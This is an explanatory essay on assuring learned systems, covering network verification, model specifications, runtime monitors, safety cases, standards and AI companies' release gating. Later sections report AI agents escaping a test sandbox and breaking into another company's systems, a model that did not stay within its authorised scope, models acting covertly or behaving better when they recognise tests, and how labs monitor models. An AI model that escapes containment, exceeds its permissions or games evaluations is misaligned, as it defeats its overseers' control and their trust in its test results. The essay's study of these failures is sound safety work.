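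| Classifies photographs with VGG16, an older type of network | 138 million | The class stays the same when between one and all of the 150,528 input values change |

Tools attempted to verify each network in the competition, but they did not necessarily prove every property. The parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a change to one pixel of a large network's input may be easier to analyse than a change to every pixel of a small one's. The vision transformers are related to the networks behind today's language models. Because vision transformers are hard to verify, the competing team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A seventh competition was due in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

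Verification tools can contain bugs. A competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One of its problem sets contains only false properties, with counterexamples placed where the usual searches tend to miss them. A tool that reports a proof of one of these properties probably has a bug.

The proofs also depend on assumptions about the surrounding software, like those of ordinary programs. Alberti and colleagues note that software often rescales the inputs before they reach the network, and the standard property language doesn't record this step. If the website converted typing speeds wrongly, a proof about the network would still be valid but would apply to the wrong speeds. Most tools also express properties in exact arithmetic, while the network rounds its numbers. The sentence classifier's region is the smallest box, in a space of 30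 numbers, that contains a sentence and a set of rewordings, and a customer may find another rewording that falls outside it.

CAISAR lets engineers write properties that the standard language can't express, including properties of two networks at once. One example states that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 on every valid input. A proof of this would be useful after retraining, because it would show that the model's scores had changed by no more than that amount, even on valid inputs that no test covers. A team would have to exclude the inputs it had retrained the model to handle differently.

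### Are behaviour documents specifications?

Language models can have billions of parameters, and few of the requirements people have for them are numerical limits. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, conclude that nobody can completely specify or analyse the behaviour of machines that use such models from the model alone. They propose concentrating formal proofs on the parts around the model.

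Developers have described the behaviour they want in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by who gives them, sets limits that users can't override, and includes sample conversations with good and bad replies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Most of it explains aims and reasons, because Anthropic generally prefers developing a model's judgement to giving it strict rules.

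Others can consult these documents, and people wrote them without copying a finished model's behavior. Their publishers also control the changes. But editing a document doesn't change the model until it is trained further, so a tester has to know which version the model was meant to follow.

Deciding whether an output is right is the hardest condition to meet. A prohibition on helping to make nerve gas settles most cases, so it works as a partial specification. But given an instruction to be honest and considerate, two careful readers can disagree about whether a model gave the right reply to someone who asked if their novel was any good. By the definitions used here, such instructions are closer to requirements than to specifications. The sample conversations in the Model Spec help in the same way as examples in agile development. They settle individual cases but leave the ones between them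 open.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that model specifications leave unsettled. They generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers found some principles in the specifications that contradicted each other and others that were open to several readings. For example, an instruction to assume that users mean well can conflict with a duty to withhold dangerous help.

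The researchers also tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five violated it on the same request 5 to 13 times as often when the request was one that had divided the twelve models. The researchers had chosen difficult requests, so these results don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. Some of the researchers also worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

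The test oracle was also uncertain. Three language models graded the responses, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent violations may therefore be matters of interpretation.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies a lower standard by testing whether a company's models follow the company's own document when its own models are the judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements of intended behaviour. A model that passes this check may still be wrong, because the judge may misread the document in the same way the model does.

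Zhang and colleagues' method is similar to comparing separate implementations of one specification. When twelve models respond differently to the same request, the disagreement can help the document's writers find an ambiguous clause, which they can rewrite or illustrate with another example. The method misses any clause that all twelve models misread in the same way, and models trained on much the same text may well share misreadings.

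## Which parts of the practice can be used on learned systems?

The website's owners can put their login model through most of the traditional stages, even though they can't write a complete specification for it. The checks then apply mainly to the data, the conditions of use and the software around the model.

The owners can state where they will use the model instead of writing a full specification. Engineers call this an operational design domain. The owners might use the model only for personal accounts and keep the old rule for business accounts that several employees share. They can also set requirements for the data, such as at least 5,000 attempts by travelling customers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Defense Department, limits its main claim to a system operating within its defined scope.

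A narrow domain makes assurance easier because the system meets less variety, as a car does on a motorway compared with city streets. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the system then has to detect when it is outside its domain, and that engineers have to check this detection too. A car has to work out from its sensors that it has left the motorway, whereas the website can look up the type of account in a database.

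Engineers also list hazards before they build anything. In one traditional method, they take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also asking what would happen if it were biased, offensive or a lie. This works best for a system with one job, because the job limits what can go wrong. An AI medical adviser doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons, so its developers can block the subject, but the developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't foresee every use.

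Design review becomes a review of the data and the planned tests. An active question in Parnas and Weiss's style might be "Which break-ins would the fraud staff never hear about, and how are those attempts labelled?" Reviewers also need to question the tests. For example, developers can check a lending model for racial bias by running each application twice, with a different race entered each time, and comparing the decisions. That test would miss a model that infers race from the postcode, which is the same in both runs.

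Outsiders can do some of this reviewing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which reviewers interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, then grade both the development process and its results. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the procedure. The early results were encouraging, but its designers ran the trials themselves.

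Acceptance becomes a statistical test on data that the developers haven't seen. Suppose the owners want 95% confidence that the model admits fewer than one in a thousand strangers. By the rule for failure-free tests, they need about 3,000 attempts by strangers, all refused. If one login attempt in a thousand comes from a stranger, they have to collect three million attempts, three times as many as they had for training. Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers of AI systems often need more data than they can feasibly collect. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the usual AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests of this kind, so a high score on them can't support such a claim.

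Red-teaming a learned system differs most from red-teaming ordinary software after the team finds a flaw. The flaw hypothesis method relies on tracing a flaw to its cause. If a stranger gets past the login model by typing slowly, the team can't trace the failure to a line of code or a design decision. The developers can add slow typists to the training data and hope that the model also learns to catch similar tricks.

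After the attack on KataGo, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried this kind of repair on Go programs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, they tested three defences, including training on examples of the attack. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained to beat them. A red-team report on a learned system is therefore best read as a sample of its failures rather than a list of repairs to make.

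### Can conventional software keep a learned system safe?

Engineers can sometimes get strong assurance for a whole system without much trust in its learned part by using a monitor, or guard, to check that part's actions while the system runs. Zheng and colleagues describe a version called Simplex, in which a learned controller normally operates the machine and a verified safe controller takes over when the monitor detects a problem.

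Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a marked block of airspace. Building the monitor takes several steps:

1. The engineers state the limit in terms that ordinary software can check, here the aircraft's position.
2. They give the monitor a conventional navigation system, so that it doesn't depend on anything the learned part reports.
3. They work out how early it must act. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres a second, the monitor takes half a second to react and the aircraft needs 80 metres to turn, the monitor has to step in at least 90 metres from the boundary.
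4. They build a conventional guidance system that can turn the aircraft back, and verify it together with the monitor.

The learned part is now unrestricted inside the boundary. The argument still depends on facts about the world, such as the turning distance in a strong wind, and it covers only one hazard. It gives no assurance that the aircraft will do its job or avoid another aircraft in the same airspace.

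The website's old login routine is already a monitor of this kind. If the owners leave it running around the model, it will lock an account after five wrong passwords, whatever score the model gives. But it can't detect a stranger with a stolen password.

A self-driving car has the same difficulty. Its monitor can use ordinary physics to calculate whether a planned turn leaves enough room, but the calculation depends on the positions of people nearby, which usually come from the learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the monitor can approve a route that would hit her.

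In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the investigation, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never established where she was heading. A monitor that used the same information could not have checked her path.

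Engineers can give the monitor its own simpler sensors, such as a radar that triggers the brakes for any object ahead. Existing systems like this are crude. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. A monitor that braked hard for every cardboard box would also make the ride unpleasant and possibly dangerous.

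Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour layers. A second learned system, with different perception software, looks for hazards early and changes lanes to avoid the box, so the conventional brake rarely has to act. They compare this with nuclear plants, where a limiting system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns. The second system may fail on the same difficult scenes as the first, as Knight and Leveson's programs did on difficult inputs, so strong assurance has to come from the brake. If the brake can't prevent sideways collisions, the layers don't give strong assurance against them. Sometimes it is easier to change the system's job, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

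### Monitoring language models

A sandbox is the closest thing to a marked block of airspace for a language model. It is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks the model can reach. Sandboxes are ordinary software, but their makers can leave gaps that a capable model may find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

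OpenAI then tightened its isolation, but on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Isolating a model doesn't reveal whether it uses its permitted access properly, so OpenAI also monitors what its models do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), learned classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing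 cost of running the models it covers. The monitors may well catch many problems, but they are learned systems too, so OpenAI can't verify them the way engineers could verify the aircraft's monitors.

### Assurance cases and AMLAS

Someone has to decide whether all this evidence is enough, and an assurance case sets out the reasoning. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

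The best-known guide to writing such cases for learned components is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York, including Habli, published in 2021. It has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument explaining what that evidence supports.

Take a car that uses a learned detector to find pedestrians. The main claim might be that on city streets in daylight, at up to 30 miles an hour, the car will stop at least a metre short of anyone standing in its path. The engineers first turn this into a requirement for the detector. At 30 miles an hour the car covers about 7 metres in a reaction time of half a second, and then needs about 13 metres to brake on a dry road. With the one-metre margin, the detector has to find the pedestrian at least 21 metres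 away. The rest of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 21 metres is early enough | Braking calculations and track tests | A wet road, or a pedestrian who steps out at 10 metres |
| The data represent the people and streets the car will meet | Counts by age, clothing, wheelchair use and light | Wrong labels, or a group that nobody thought to count |
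| The trained detector finds pedestrians at that distance often enough | Results on independent test data | Too few tests, or a retrained copy that behaves differently |
| The detector works in the car as it did in the tests | Road trials and sensor checks | A dirty lens or a new type of camera |

The layout helps a critic find the weakest step and shows how doubts accumulate. If the main claim depends on all four smaller claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

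A neat structure can also make a bad argument harder to notice. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that automatically blocks a release when evidence is missing. In one example, a system that answers questions from documents counts as "truthful" if the documents are accurate and it usually retrieves the right ones. But a language model can misread an accurate document, so the answers could be wrong even when both conditions are met.

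The case also needs updating once the car is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording every time the car comes within a metre of a pedestrian, even if nobody is hurt. Frequent close passes by one car may mean it has a faulty sensor, while frequent close passes across the fleet suggest that the case itself is wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

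### What do the standards require?

Standards for learned components are newer and less settled than those for ordinary software. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a second issue of its machine-learning guidance in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them. In November 2025 it put more detailed proposals out for consultation. EASA's guidance extends the V-model into a W by adding a second V, in which engineers specify the data, train the model and verify it before the usual integration tests.

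SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983, a process standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard.

These documents help a developer and a regulator agree on what evidence to collect. Like ordinary software standards, they don't establish how often the product will fail.

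### How AI companies decide whether to release a model

Companies that develop general-purpose models have a harder task than carmakers, because they don't know where people will use their products. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, are hard to carry out for a model that could be part of almost any system. The next two, specification and verification, are hard because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. The eighth step, the assurance case, relies on the other seven.

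The companies instead look for particular dangers. With a major release they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's test results, including red-team findings, and describes the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. These thresholds resemble the Common Criteria's levels of attacker, although here the attacker may be the product itself.

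In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained smaller models and tested whether they behaved as intended. That was a sensible precaution, though the Ariane 5 failure shows the risk of relying on evidence from a smaller predecessor.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Several of the proposals are familiar from ordinary software assurance:

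- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run also answer for the case in their performance reviews.
- Developers keep track of everything a model's output feeds into, such as training data or grades for other models, so that they can undo the effects if the model turns out to be misaligned. This is change-impact analysis applied to models.
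- If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- Agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter, so investigators can rely on them after an incident.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how models are used inside or outside the company.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

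GPT-6.1 Astra repeatedly violated one clear requirement, that it should do only what it has permission to do, and this was enough to refuse the release even without a full specification of the model. Passing the same tests would have been much weaker evidence for releasing it, because the model might still have failed in some way that nobody tested. The refusal shows that the gate could stop a product the company wanted to sell, but outsiders can't tell from this one case how many unsafe models it would let through.

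### What if a model can tell that it is being tested?

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model can also pick up signs of a test, such as an invented company or a temptation that is too convenient, and may then behave differently even if nobody intended it to. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to distinguish tests from real use.

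Failure rates measured in testing are unreliable if a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model would break a rule in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and follows the rule in all of those. It will then break the rule in only 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 1% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10%.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the study reached 92%. Being asked probably makes the task easier than noticing a test unprompted. But Anthropic's system card reports that Claude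 Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The true rate of recognition may have been higher, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model took fewer covert actions when its written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, and they couldn't rule out that recognition of the tests accounted for part of the improvement.

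These models are old, and the percentages depend heavily on how obvious the tests are. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend measuring how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, so that the model doesn't learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Monitoring models in real use avoids part of the problem, since there is no test to recognise, but it detects failures only as they happen.

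### How strong are these safety cases?

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby complained that the company and government safety frameworks they had examined relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming. None of the frameworks mentioned independent guards or layers of defence. When a test revealed a problem, developers adjusted the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to leaving a fox in charge of the henhouse. They also found it odd to speak of existential risk, which would call for more rigour than aircraft software, and then rely on methods that couldn't show that even an aircraft's target had been met.

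OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. Its November 2026 account describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes, monitoring and alignment training, so that no single layer has to be perfect. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes. The company concedes the rest of the criticism. It calls safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Still, a weak safety case that people can inspect is better than an unwritten judgement, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it acts on some of its evidence.

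That reply supports using safety cases to refuse or delay a model's release. It gives much less support to claiming that a released model is safe, particularly when the case's reviewers work for the company that wrote it. Each manager may have a veto, but they share an employer, a schedule and probably many assumptions. Large software projects bring in independent checkers for this reason.

Outside checkers would also need measurements they can repeat. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders have proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross agreed capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories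 and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The company's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
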